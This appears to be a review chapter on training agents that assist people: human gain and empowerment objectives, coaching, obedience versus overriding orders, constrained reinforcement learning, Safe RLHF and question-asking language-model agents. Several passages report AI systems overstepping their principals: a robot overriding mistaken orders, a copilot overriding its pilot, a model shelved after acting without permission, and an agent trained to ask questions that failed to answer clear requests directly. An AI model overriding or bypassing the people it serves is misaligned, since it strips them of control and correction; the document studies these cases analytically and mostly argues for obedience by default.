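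### Why the baseline alone can't explain the result

Paying an idle agent 0 instead of 5 looks like an important change, but on average it makes no difference to what the agent learns. Suppose the program subtracts some number b(s) from the return in state s, whatever the agent does there. The average effect of b(s) on the policy update is

Σ π(a|s) × ∇log π(a|s) × b(s) = b(s) × ∇Σ π(a|s) = b(s) × ∇1 = 0

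where the sums run over the possible actions. The probabilities of the actions always add up to 1, so a change that makes all of them more likely at once is impossible, and the effects cancel. V₀ and D depend on the state and on what the player has done so far, but not on the agent's current action, so both drop out.

In the example with scores of 5 and 7, suppose the agent idles half the time and helps half the time. The plain-sum method subtracts the average score of 6, so idling gets −1 and helping gets +1. The human-gain method subtracts V₀ = 5 and then D = 2, so idling gets −2 and helping gets 0. Helping scores 2 points more than idling under both methods, and the average update is the same.

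Gao and colleagues say that they also filter out samples in which the agent's action did not help. Such a filter would change the average update, because whether a sample is kept depends on the action. But their equation for the policy contains no filter, and their detailed algorithm updates the policy on every sample and filters only the samples that train D.

If the actual code does filter the policy's samples, the agent could learn to prefer doing nothing to helping a little. For example, three equally likely actions with gains of 0, 1 and 3 give D = 2. Without the filter, their adjustments are −2, −1 and +1. With it, the idle action (gain 0) is removed and gets no adjustment, while the mildly helpful action (gain 1) still gets −1.

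Without a filter, the advantage over the plain sum must come from other parts of the training. One possible source is the baseline, since a good one makes individual updates less erratic without changing their average. V₀ had 12 hours of training before the policy began to change, while the plain-sum agent's equivalent network seems to have learned alongside its policy. Another possible source is PPO, which limits positive and negative updates differently, so shifting all the numbers down can affect learning. D shifts them down because it averages only the positive gains. Training one agent with V₀ but without D, and another with a filter on the policy, would help to separate these explanations.

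Human gain is still useful for judging an agent after training, because a player's score with the agent doesn't show how much the agent helped. A player who scores 5 with the agent may also score 5 without it.

### Widening what the person can bring about

Human gain needs a list of the person's goals. An agent can do without one if it tries to increase her empowerment, meaning how much her actions can affect what happens. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use the standard definition:

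E(s) = max I(her next T actions; the state after T steps | s)

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and the maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. If the result of each action is certain, E(s) is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states she can reach. With four reachable states, E(s) is 2 bits, and opening a door that raises the number to eight increases it to 3 bits. Opening a door increases E(s) only if she can use it to get somewhere new. In Du and colleagues' example, a robot leaves one door shut because it is too small for the person, and another because it leads to a room she can already reach.

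The agent then trains on another weighted sum, the task reward plus c × E(s). Du and colleagues first tried this measure in a grid where heavy blocks surround a simulated person and the agent can move them. They compared it with an agent that inferred her goal from her movements. When the inferring agent considered two possible goals and one was right, it always got her there, in 2.6 steps on average. It succeeded only 55% of the time when neither was right, and 50% when every square was a possible goal. It failed when it pushed a block onto the goal, because the person then waited next to the block and the agent learned nothing new. The agent that maximised empowerment always succeeded but took 4.8 steps on average.

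They also had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot that couldn't see the landing site. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so the program simulated ten random continuations from each state and measured how far apart they ended. Adding this measure to the copilot's reward raised successful landings from 17% to 33% (p < 0.0001), mainly because the copilot learned to steady the craft. With too much weight on empowerment, the copilot overrode the pilot and kept the craft hovering, because landing would have ended her choice of where to go, even though she wanted to land.

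Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure the influence a person's actual behaviour has, rather than the most influence she could have. Their "effective empowerment" adds up, over time, the information each of her actions carries about later states. Suppose the cook is equally likely to fetch a plate or an onion. If she delivers the soup after fetching a plate and the agent delivers it after she fetches an onion, her action carries one bit of information about who delivers. It carries none if the agent always delivers. An agent that takes over the kitchen therefore lowers her empowerment in this respect, even if it serves more soup.

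Myers and colleagues prove that high effective empowerment guarantees the person a minimum average reward across all the goals she might have. The proof assumes that goals are spread evenly over possible states, that every state is reachable, that she tends to choose better actions and that the agent looks far enough ahead. Real cooks' goals are not spread evenly, since hardly anyone wants a kitchen with onions on every counter. A good average over all goals is therefore weak evidence of her reward for the goal she has.

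The agent was tested in three Overcooked kitchens with a model trained to imitate human play, not with real people. Their teams scored 72, 8.4 and 91, while the same model paired with a helper acting at random scored 59, 6.0 and 69. The model earned most of the score without useful help, so the agent contributed much less than the raw scores suggest.

Myers and colleagues also say the main risk is that people often want things that reduce their options. An assistant shouldn't discourage a couple from having a child just because it would limit their choice of vacations. The cook who has decided on tomato soup doesn't need the agent to keep onion soup possible. Empowerment is therefore most useful while the agent has little idea what the person wants, and goal inference is most useful once it has a good idea. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two, since an agent that had blocked the person's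 goal by mistake would unblock it if it tried to increase their options.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to training a coding assistant. The assistant learns from existing programs to write the predictable part of the code and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. A language model estimates the probability of each piece of the upcoming code, and the training example ends before the product of these probabilities falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, two pieces at 0.9 each pass because their product is 0.81. A third piece at 0.3 would lower the product to about 0.24, so the assistant should leave that piece to the programmer.

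Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained version with a cap on the length of its suggestions. They preferred the trained one 78% of the time (p = 0.015), although it made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, compared with 333) and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained version's. The evidence that the trained assistant helps programmers solve more problems comes from simulated programmers. Shorter suggestions are also easier to accept, so part of the preference may be for an assistant that interrupts less.

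Newer measures are meant to account for what people know and can do. The one in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) is based on a person's ability to bring about whatever conditions she might want, given what she expects the agent and other people to do. An action that she doesn't know about, or whose effect she can't predict, should then add little to her power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) adds the problem of weighing several people's power against each other, which arises, for example, when giving one cook sole use of the stove increases her options but leaves everyone else with fewer.

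### Helping now or building her skill

An agent can raise a person's score without making her any better at the task. Suppose she scores 5 alone. A helper raises her score to 7 while it is there, but after ten rounds she still scores 5 without it. A coach raises her score only to 6 during those rounds, but afterwards she scores 7 alone. Over the ten rounds, the helper has a human gain of 20 and the coach has 10, so training on gain within the session would produce the helper.

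In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe coaching as a game between two players with different goals. The learner wants to do well now and is happy to rely on the coach, while the coach is rewarded with the return the learner would earn from that point on without help.

Their coach teaches people to fly a racing drone through gates in a simulator. The drone carries out a blend of two commands:

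executed command = λ × expert's command + (1 − λ) × learner's command

The expert is another trained policy, and the coach only chooses λ for each control, where 1 means the expert flies and 0 means the learner does. Estimating what the learner could do alone at every moment would be slow, so training rewards the coach for each increase in a simulated learner's skill. That skill may change after each success or failure, with probabilities the researchers chose. Beginners gain most from success, and skilled learners gain more from failure than beginners do. With a real person, the coach estimates her skill at each gate from how quickly she passes it.

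In the test, 33 people each trained for about 40 minutes with one of three AI coaches. Those with the new coach cut their lap times by an average of 27.9% (p = 0.005). Lap times fell by an average of 11.3% with a coach that reduced its help on a fixed schedule and 6.2% with one that intervened as little as possible, but neither change was statistically significant. Failures per lap fell by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.1, respectively.

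Wang, Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that their coach is better, but direct comparisons between the coaches gave p-values between 0.09 and 0.16. With 11 people per group, the results are promising but not conclusive. Everyone had an AI coach, so the study doesn't show how much people would have improved by practising alone. It also doesn't show whether the skill lasts, because the final test was two laps right after training.

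Whether an agent should coach at all depends on the person. A trainee pilot will eventually have to fly without the copilot, so it makes sense to let her crash a few simulated drones while she learns. Someone who just wants dinner made may resent an agent that lets her burn it so that she learns to cook. The agent could ask whether the person wants coaching or just wants the task done, since the task score doesn't measure that preference.

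### When an order conflicts with what she seems to want

A cook tells the agent to fetch a plate, but she is already holding one and the pot is empty. The agent infers that she meant to ask for an onion. It can do what she said or what it thinks she wants.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* makes a formal case for the second. In its model, a person who knows what she wants gives an order at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. The benefit of letting the robot decide is

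Δ = E[reward of the robot's choice − reward of following the order]

If the robot has correct models of the person's possible preferences and of how she makes mistakes, and chooses the action that looks best given all her orders so far, Δ is never negative, and it is positive unless she always gives the best order. A robot that always obeys can't do better than her own judgement, because it also carries out her mistaken orders. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car, which shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. The more mistakes a person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by overriding her, but the more slowly it learns her preferences from her orders.

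The case for obedience is that the agent's models will be wrong. Suppose a cook gives 100 orders, 90 of them right, and each right action is worth 1 point. An agent that always obeys earns 90 points. If it overrides ten orders, eight of which were mistakes, and finds the right action each time, it earns 96. If it misunderstands her and only two of the ten were mistakes, it earns 84. To do better than by obeying, an agent has to be right in more than half of its disagreements with its partner, and those disagreements are most likely where its model of the partner is missing something.

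In the paper's simulations, too, a robot whose model left out features that the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Including features that the person didn't care about made the robot more obedient and did little harm. A developer who isn't sure whether people mind where the agent stands should therefore include the agent's position in the model.

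The paper also tests a ten-order trial period like the one Carey discusses. For each order, the robot finds the preferences that best explain that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action. A robot that estimates preferences this way will agree with any order that is best under some preference it can represent, so if it often disagrees, it should keep obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than one without the trial period when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. The test relies on people's orders making sense under some preference, and it can't detect an error that doesn't show up in the first ten orders.

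For a kitchen agent, obeying the cook is the better default. An unneeded plate wastes a few seconds, and she can see what went wrong and correct it. If the agent wrongly overrides her, she doesn't get the action she asked for and may not know why. McDonald and Gonzalez's participants also enjoyed a partner less when it seemed to ignore settings they had chosen. Overriding is easier to justify when the cook has probably made a mistake and following her order would do serious damage.

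The agent can also say what it thinks is wrong before acting. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), participants judge a robot's responses in short scenarios, using measures that include trust, safety and blame. In one scenario, a supervisor tells a robot to lift a crate that is too heavy for it. The robot can comply, refuse and say that it is worried about safety, or refuse and offer to bring a dolly. The kitchen agent has an easier choice because it can fetch the plate and also mention that the pot is empty.

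## Treating a person's limits as constraints

An order to fetch a plate ends once the plate arrives, but an order to stay out of the cook's corner holds for the whole round, however much the agent could gain by going in. If the cook says she would rather the agent stayed out, she is stating a preference, and a few extra dishes might make up for the intrusion. But if she says "don't come in here while I'm frying", no number of extra dishes makes going in acceptable. The easiest way to include that prohibition in training is to penalize the agent for going in, but this turns the prohibition back into a preference, because enough extra dishes can outweigh the penalty.

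### What a penalty can buy

Some limits allow a small amount of the unwanted behavior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cook will tolerate at most one entry into her corner per round. The agent can follow Plan A, which avoids her corner and earns 10 points, or Plan B, which cuts through it three times and earns 18.

If the penalty is 2 points per entry, B scores 18 − 6 = 12 and A scores 10, so training selects B. Training selects A only when the penalty is above (18 − 10) / 3, or about 2.67 points per entry.

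A developer can calculate that figure here because there are only two plans, but in practice the agent discovers its plans during training. If it finds a faster version of B that earns 28, the penalty must exceed 6. A penalty of 100 would cover both cases, but then the agent won't use even the one entry that the cook allows. It may also learn to stand still if its early exploration keeps taking it into the corner, much as the PPO agent in Minecraft learned to stop placing blocks.

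### A budget for violations

A constrained Markov decision process keeps violations separate from the reward. As *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) sets out, it adds a cost function and a threshold d to the ordinary decision process. In the example, the cost is 1 each time the agent enters the corner, and d is 1. The problem is then to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

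where J_R(π) is the policy's expected return and J_C(π) is its expected total cost per round. A problem can have several costs, each with its own threshold.

A common way to solve it is to use a Lagrange multiplier, which is a penalty λ that changes during training. The policy maximises

J_R(π) − λ × [J_C(π) − d]

while λ follows a rule that *Improving Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method* (2021) gives as

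λ ← max(0, λ + η × [J_C(π) − d])

Here η sets the size of each adjustment. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds its allowance and falls while it stays below it.

Suppose λ starts at 0 and η is 0.1. The agent chooses B, which exceeds the allowance by 2, so λ rises by 0.2. After 14 such updates, λ is 2.8 and A has become the better choice. Plan A leaves the allowance unused, so λ now falls by 0.1 per update, and training enters a cycle:

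| λ | Plan A scores | Plan B scores | Agent chooses | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 10 | 9.6 | A | 2.7 |
| 2.7 | 10 | 9.9 | A | 2.6 |
| 2.6 | 10 | 10.2 | B | 2.8 |

The agent chooses B a third of the time. It enters the corner once per round on average, which is the allowance. Its expected return is (10 + 10 + 18) / 3, or 12.67. A real policy network changes more gradually and may settle on a random mix of the two plans or keep swinging between them.

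λ stays close to 2.67, which means that each further entry the cook allowed would add 2.67 points to the expected return. The developer can tell her how much her limit lowers that return, instead of guessing the right penalty beforehand.

The deep-learning version usually replaces the known scores with two value networks, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a reward critic and a cost critic. The cost critic estimates how many violations are still to come, and training uses this estimate to determine whether an action leads to more violations than expected.

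This method doesn't protect anyone while the agent is learning. In the example, the agent chose B 14 times before λ was high enough to stop it. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that such training ensures safety only when it converges to a solution, so the early stages should run in a simulator. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024) warns that setting the threshold arbitrarily low can produce a policy that fails at its task.

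### When an average is not what she meant

The constraint above limits the average, so it permits three entries in a third of the rounds. That suits a person who cares about the total. If the agent runs a noisy blender or interrupts her with questions, one bad round and two quiet ones may be no worse for her than three ordinary rounds. An average limit works when each violation causes a small, reversible harm and the harms simply add up.

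It doesn't suit a cook who means "at most once in any round". Suppose there is also a plan C, which enters the corner once and earns 12. C is the best plan that always respects her limit, but no fixed penalty makes C the top-scoring plan, because B scores higher than C when the penalty is below 2.67 and A scores higher than C when it is above 2. Multiplier training won't produce C either, because mixing A and B earns 12.67 within the same average limit.

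*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) attributes this kind of problem to averaging over all episodes, which hides which ones broke the limit. It proposes letting the agent observe how much of the limit it has used so far, and penalising it within each episode for going over. In the example, the agent would be penalised only for entries after the first. Plan C would then incur no penalty and would score best at any penalty above 3, even 100. The penalty still needs tuning for each environment, and the agent can still break the limit by mistake or in a situation it hasn't trained on.

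If a single violation could burn someone, the program has to block the action outright. A separate check, often called a shield, sits between the policy and the environment and removes forbidden actions before the agent can take them. This requires several things:

- The program must be able to detect the limit. It needs to know where the corner begins and where the agent is at every step.
- It must predict what each action leads to. In a grid kitchen, checking the next tile is enough. A robot that needs half a metre to stop has to slow down before it reaches the corner.
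- The agent must always have a permitted action left. A rule such as "never stand next to her" can fail because she may walk up to the agent. "Never move toward her when she is within two tiles" depends only on the agent.
- The policy must not be able to change the check, and should train with it in place. An agent that learned plan B without the check may spend the round walking into an invisible wall.
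- The cook needs a way to lift the block, for example if she wants help with a fire.

Developers have found that training doesn't reliably keep capable agents within their instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure in a long-running model used internally, which led the company to pause access to the model that summer. OpenAI shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 after it went ahead with tasks in internal tests without asking for permission, according to the Wall Street Journal report summarised in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

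### Inferring limits from what people avoid

Blocking and budgets both need somebody to state the limits, and people often can't list theirs. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers limits from recordings of experts who already keep to them. For example, if experienced cooks always follow plan A although plan B would earn 8 points more, something in B is probably off limits. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews this approach.

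*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the basic design. A neural network estimates the probability that a stretch of behaviour is allowed. Training adjusts the network to make recordings of people's behaviour as likely as possible, assuming that those people were getting as much reward as their limits allowed.

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) report in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that limits learned this way can carry over to agents with different bodies or rewards. A robot could therefore learn from people where not to go, even if it moves differently and does a different job.

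The evidence comes mostly from artificial tests. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) built a common benchmark in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designing the limits themselves and training expert agents to supply the demonstrations. This can show whether a method recovers a limit the researchers set, but people's behaviour is harder to interpret. The researchers' own method keeps a probability distribution over possible limits instead of a single best guess. That helps when, for example, plan B passes both the corner and the stove, and the recordings don't show which one the cooks were avoiding.

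A more basic problem is that the method assumes the reward is known and learns only the limits, as *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) states of its own approach. A cook may stick to plan A because she likes the walk or never thought of plan B. The network would record her habit as a prohibition, and the agent would give up 8 points per round to follow a rule that doesn't exist. Showing her the inferred limits and asking which are real would catch many such errors.

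### Separate judgements of helpfulness and harm

People can also identify violations when they see them. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used such judgements to train a language model that answers questions. A detailed answer to a dangerous question may be both helpful and harmful, so asking only which of two answers is better forces the judge to decide how much harm a given amount of help is worth. Dai and colleagues instead asked crowdworkers to rank each pair of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The crowdworkers also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, after checking it against 14 categories of harm.

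The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model of the usual kind. The harm judgements trained a cost model C, which needed something extra. Comparisons fix only the differences between scores, but a limit needs a zero point. The training loss for the cost model therefore adds a term for each labelled answer y:

−log σ(s × C(y))

Here s is +1 if the answer is harmful and −1 if it is harmless, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The term is small when harmful answers have costs above 0 and harmless ones have costs below 0. This is mathematically the same as comparing each answer with an imaginary one whose cost is exactly 0.

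The researchers wanted every answer to have a cost of at most 0. They found that too difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead and trained with a Lagrange multiplier. As in the kitchen, an average can hide violations. If nine answers had a cost of −1 and one had a cost of +5, the average would be −0.4, which satisfies the limit of 0 even though one answer is clearly harmful.

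Crowdworkers agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% of judgements, respectively) than when they gave a single overall preference (62%). *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a related dataset, also found no significant correlation between the helpfulness reward and the safety label, so one can't replace the other.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, for three rounds. The share of harmful answers on their test questions fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. In head-to-head comparisons by human judges, the model's Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. By the usual Elo formula, the final model would win about 89% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

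The multiplier doesn't explain all of that, because each round also added new judgements, and later rounds added harder questions. A comparison with fixed penalties is a better test of the multiplier. The researchers tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable multiplier. A finer search between 0.5 and 5 might have narrowed the gap. GPT-4 judged this comparison.

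Later methods try to enforce the limit more strictly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and aims to provide one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, another successor that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, so it should be harder for safe answers to offset harmful ones. The 2026 paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and weighs reward against cost as the model produces its answer. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original design to questions with images. All of these methods depend on the cost model. The cost model in Dai and colleagues' last round classified about 86% of answers correctly, so even a limit on every answer would have let some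 harmful ones through.

### Saying that a clip is unsafe

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, ask for the same information about an agent's movements. Their method, DROPJ, also keeps the agent out of danger while it learns. They tested it on a car-racing game in which driving on the grass counts as unsafe:

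1. A neural network learns from 600 recorded drives to predict what the game will show after each action. The result is a world model, or learned simulator.
2. A person drives in this simulator for about five minutes, deliberately including some unsafe driving.
3. The program shows her pairs of short clips from these drives. She says whether each clip is safe, and picks the better one only if both are.
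4. A reward model learns from her answers. The car then drives by imagining many sequences of actions in the simulator, carrying out the start of the best one and planning again.

Her reasons change the target that the reward model is trained to match. If only the first clip is safe, the target probability of preferring it is 1. If both are safe and she likes the first better, it is 0.75. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a target of 0.75 is met when the clips' returns differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. With a target of 1, the difference keeps growing for as long as training continues, so the reward model ends up giving safety more weight than speed.

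With 500 answers, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than either of two versions that learned from preferences alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.02). It slowed down for turns, and it scored significantly lower than one of those versions. The safety questions added only about four minutes to an hour of answering. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent that practised in the game itself drove on the grass for about 50,000 steps before it learned to drive well. DROPJ's agent never drove on the grass in training, although the recordings for its simulator included some unsafe driving by people.

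Mistakes about safety are especially harmful. When the researchers changed 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the car's driving got only a little worse. When they changed answers about unsafe clips, the driving failed at an error rate of about 15%. Excluding clips that either person skipped, a second person's answers about safety disagreed with the first person's only 2% of the time. The car trained on the second person's answers drove about as well and stayed off the grass. Each result comes from ten test drives with no partner on the track.

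DROPJ produces a single reward rather than imposing a constraint, so a large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh an unsafe step. The paper claims to prove that safety takes priority, but the proof shows only that answers about safety affect the reward model more than other answers do. The trade-off appeared in a harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars. Slightly lowering the target for potholes made the car stay on the road almost perfectly but hit more potholes, and lowering the target for grass did the opposite. Lowering the priority of avoiding other cars also led to more potholes, because collisions pushed the car into them.

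### Effects on what others can still do

Some limits concern people who aren't there to state them. An agent that finishes its round and leaves with the only key to the pantry breaks no rule on its list, but the next cook can't start. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, propose to reward the agent for what others can still achieve. When it finishes, it receives an extra

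α × Σ P(V) × V(final state)

where each V is a guess about how much return somebody could earn from that state, P(V) is the probability of that guess, and α sets how much the agent should care. Unlike empowerment, this counts what others are likely to want, not how many things they could do.

The experiments used small grid worlds. In one, two agents each need the same key to build a box. Because both act at once, the first agent receives α times the other's reward as they act. Each step subtracts one point.

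| α | First agent's return | Second agent's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so it returns the key when α exceeds 1/90. When α exceeds 1, it lets the other agent go first, which makes the first agent worse off without improving their total.

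This is another weighted sum, so a large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh harm to others. In another example, an agent that gives heavy weight to a neighbour's garden builds a fence around it, which forces a third agent to take a longer route. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also describe a version that penalises making things worse than the starting state but gives no credit for improving them. That is closer to a limit, and a developer could make it one by requiring that nobody's expected return fall below its starting value.

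Either version needs a realistic estimate of what other people want and can do, which the researchers assume rather than learn. The agent also gets the bonus only when it finishes. If the others' expected returns are negative, the agent may do better by never finishing, which would leave the next cook without the key.

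## Training language-model agents to work with users

A language-model agent can ask its user what they want, whereas a kitchen agent has to work out from the cook's movements whether she wants to deliver the soup. When a language-model agent works with a user on a document or a codebase, the state is everything the two have written so far, and an action is a whole message, an edit or a command. The user's goal is still hidden, so the problem resembles an assistance game with a fixed human model. Asking a question can reveal part of the goal but takes a little of the user's time, so training has to teach the agent when a question is worth asking.

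### What a question is worth

A user might ask an agent for a function that splits a text file into words, without saying what to do with punctuation. In this example, the numbers are invented, and a function that does what she wants is worth 1 while any other is worth 0. The agent's best guess is right 60% of the time, so guessing is worth 0.6 on average. Asking her a question tells the agent what she wants but takes time and patience worth 0.1, so asking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

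If the guess is right with probability p and asking reduces the reward by c, asking is better whenever p is below 1 − c, which is 0.9 here. If a wrong guess earns −1, perhaps because the agent deletes the wrong files, the expected reward for guessing is only 2p − 1, and asking is better until p reaches 0.95. Asking is less useful if the answer is vague. Suppose a wrong guess does no damage and her reply raises the agent's chance of being right only from 0.6 to 0.65. The expected reward is then 0.55 for asking and 0.6 for guessing, so the agent should guess.

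Ordinary training on human feedback rates one reply at a time, so a plausible function looks more useful than a question. Checking correctness automatically doesn't help, because a guess gets an average reward of 0.6, while a question gets 0, or −0.1 with the penalty for asking. Asking gets 0.9 only if the reward also covers the user's answer and the function the agent writes next.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a similar request. One model made all the letters lowercase and removed common words without asking. The simulated user corrected it, but the final code was still wrong. Another model first asked about the choice of tool, error handling and installation, and its code then passed every test. A language model that judged only the first replies rated the first model's guess as more helpful than the second model's questions. Both replies scored 0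 for correctness. When the rewards included the next two or three turns, the questions scored much higher.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

CollabLLM calculates such a reward by playing the conversation forward. For each candidate reply m:

1. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It has a goal g that the agent can't see, such as producing a particular article.
2. The agent and the simulated user continue for up to w more turns.
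3. The program scores the resulting conversation. The average score over such continuations is the reward for m.

In symbols,

reward(m) = E[R(conversation so far + m + simulated turns; g)]

R = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The task score compares the final product with a reference answer. Tokens are the word fragments that the user reads and writes, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Another language model rates how interactive the conversation was, from 0 to 1.

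The window w has to be long enough to capture the benefit of the agent's questions. Suppose the user has left out two details, the agent guesses each correctly 60% of the time, and each question carries a penalty of 0.1. Guessing both is worth 0.36, asking about one and guessing the other is worth 0.5, and asking about both is worth 0.8. If the simulation stops after one question, the reward can't reflect the value of asking both. In Wu and colleagues' tests, longer windows generally worked better, but they settled on two turns to limit the amount of simulation.

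They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with several algorithms. The table shows the version trained with online direct preference optimization (DPO). This method makes the better-scoring reply in each pair more likely and the other less likely, without a separate reward model. BLEU measures how much the wording overlaps with the reference article.

| Model | Article (BLEU) | Code passing tests | Maths solved | Interactivity on articles |
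|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 |
| Untrained, told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 |

The paper reports an 18.5% improvement in task performance, but this is an average of relative gains over the model told to ask questions. The absolute gains are between 1.8 and 4 points. Interactivity rose much more, but that gain is less impressive because the training reward included a similar score.

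That part of the reward may also teach the agent to ask too many questions. If an unnecessary question raises the interactivity score by 0.3 and its tokens lower the reward by 0.1, the agent gains 0.2 without improving the result. Wu and colleagues took the model trained on coding and tested it on ambiguous and clear questions about short texts. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the untrained model. But it also failed to answer 28% of the clear questions directly, compared with 10% for the untrained model.

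With the earlier values, asking a question gains 0.3 when the request is ambiguous and loses 0.1 when it is clear. CollabLLM then does better than the untrained model if more than about 14% of requests are ambiguous.

The researchers also had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three models. On average, people rated CollabLLM's interaction and documents highest. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher, and people spent 10.4% less time, than with the untrained model. They spent 15.6% less time than with the model told to ask questions. One participant said that model asked the same things "over and over". A participant also complained about having to repeat information with CollabLLM.

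This is better evidence than the simulations, but the study required at least eight turns of conversation, so writers who wanted a quick draft couldn't stop once they had one. That probably favoured the model trained for long conversations. The writers also rated the quality of their own documents.

### Credit for individual turns

Simulating how a conversation would continue after every reply takes a lot of computation. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead learns from recorded conversations. But each conversation, which can last up to ten rounds, gets only one score at the end. If the final code fails, a good question in the second round is penalized as much as the mistake in the ninth.

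Their solution is to train a critic, a network that scores each turn and that can see the reference solution. Training has two stages:

1. The critic learns each turn's advantage over what the agent would usually have done at that point. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, as in learning from clips, but compares whole conversations by their outcomes.
2. The agent trains on the critic's scores for individual turns. It never sees the reference solution.

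For example, the reference function might return zero for an empty list, but the user hasn't mentioned this. The critic can give a question about empty lists a high score even if the agent later makes an unrelated mistake. The agent learns to ask about such cases without knowing the answer in advance.

The critic calculates a turn's advantage from the average log probability of the words in the message. This stays close to the text prediction that language models already learn. Zhou and colleagues found that the critic generalised worse when they added a new output that predicts a single number.

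ColBench is a set of two collaborative tasks. In the first, the agent writes a Python function of up to 50 lines and can question a simulated user who sees the reference code. The reward is 1 if the function passes ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise. In the second, the agent designs a web page, and the simulated user describes how each draft differs from a reference page. The reward measures how similar the two pages look. Each task has over 10,000 examples.

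SWEET-RL improved success and win rates by 6 percentage points over the other multi-turn methods. Zhou and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B trained with it matched or outperformed GPT-4o on these tasks. They acknowledge that real collaborators may have only a general idea of the product they want. The benchmark instead tests whether an agent can get a complete specification from someone who already has one, which is easier than helping someone decide what they want.

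### Separate rewards for asking and for style

A final score also doesn't show whether the agent asked the user one easy question or five tiresome ones. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore reward the agent for three things: finishing the task (productivity), asking questions well (proactivity) and following the user's stated preferences about the interaction (personalization). Their training environment, UserVille, simulates users with different preferences, such as wanting short questions or none at all.

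Separate rewards for productivity, proactivity and personalization let a developer see which of the three has improved. However, the proactivity and personalization scores depend heavily on which model simulates the user. When five different models simulated the user in a coding task, the agent's productivity ranged only from 54.7 to 58.1, while its proactivity ranged from 74.9 to 89.5 and its personalization from 83.3 to 95.9. With GPT-5 as the user, the agent had its best proactivity score and its worst personalization score. A developer who tested with only one simulated user could easily mistake that model's influence on the scores for a quality of the agent.

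Sun and colleagues also ran a study with human users. Most had more than three years of coding experience and had used other coding agents. Participants didn't know which agent they were using. They could answer its questions, inspect its work, and see the full problem description and the correct code change. Having this information makes their answers and ratings more reliable, but it also makes them unlike most people who ask for help with a bug, who don't already know the solution.

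### When the partner is wrong

These methods assume that the user's answers are worth following. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) studies partners whose suggestions may mislead. In one of its tasks, a group has to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The cards show U, S, 8 and 9. The group should turn over U and 9, since an odd number on the back of U or a vowel on the back of 9 would break the rule. A partner suggests turning over 8, and an agent that simply follows suggestions will do so, even though 8 can't break the rule whatever is on its back.

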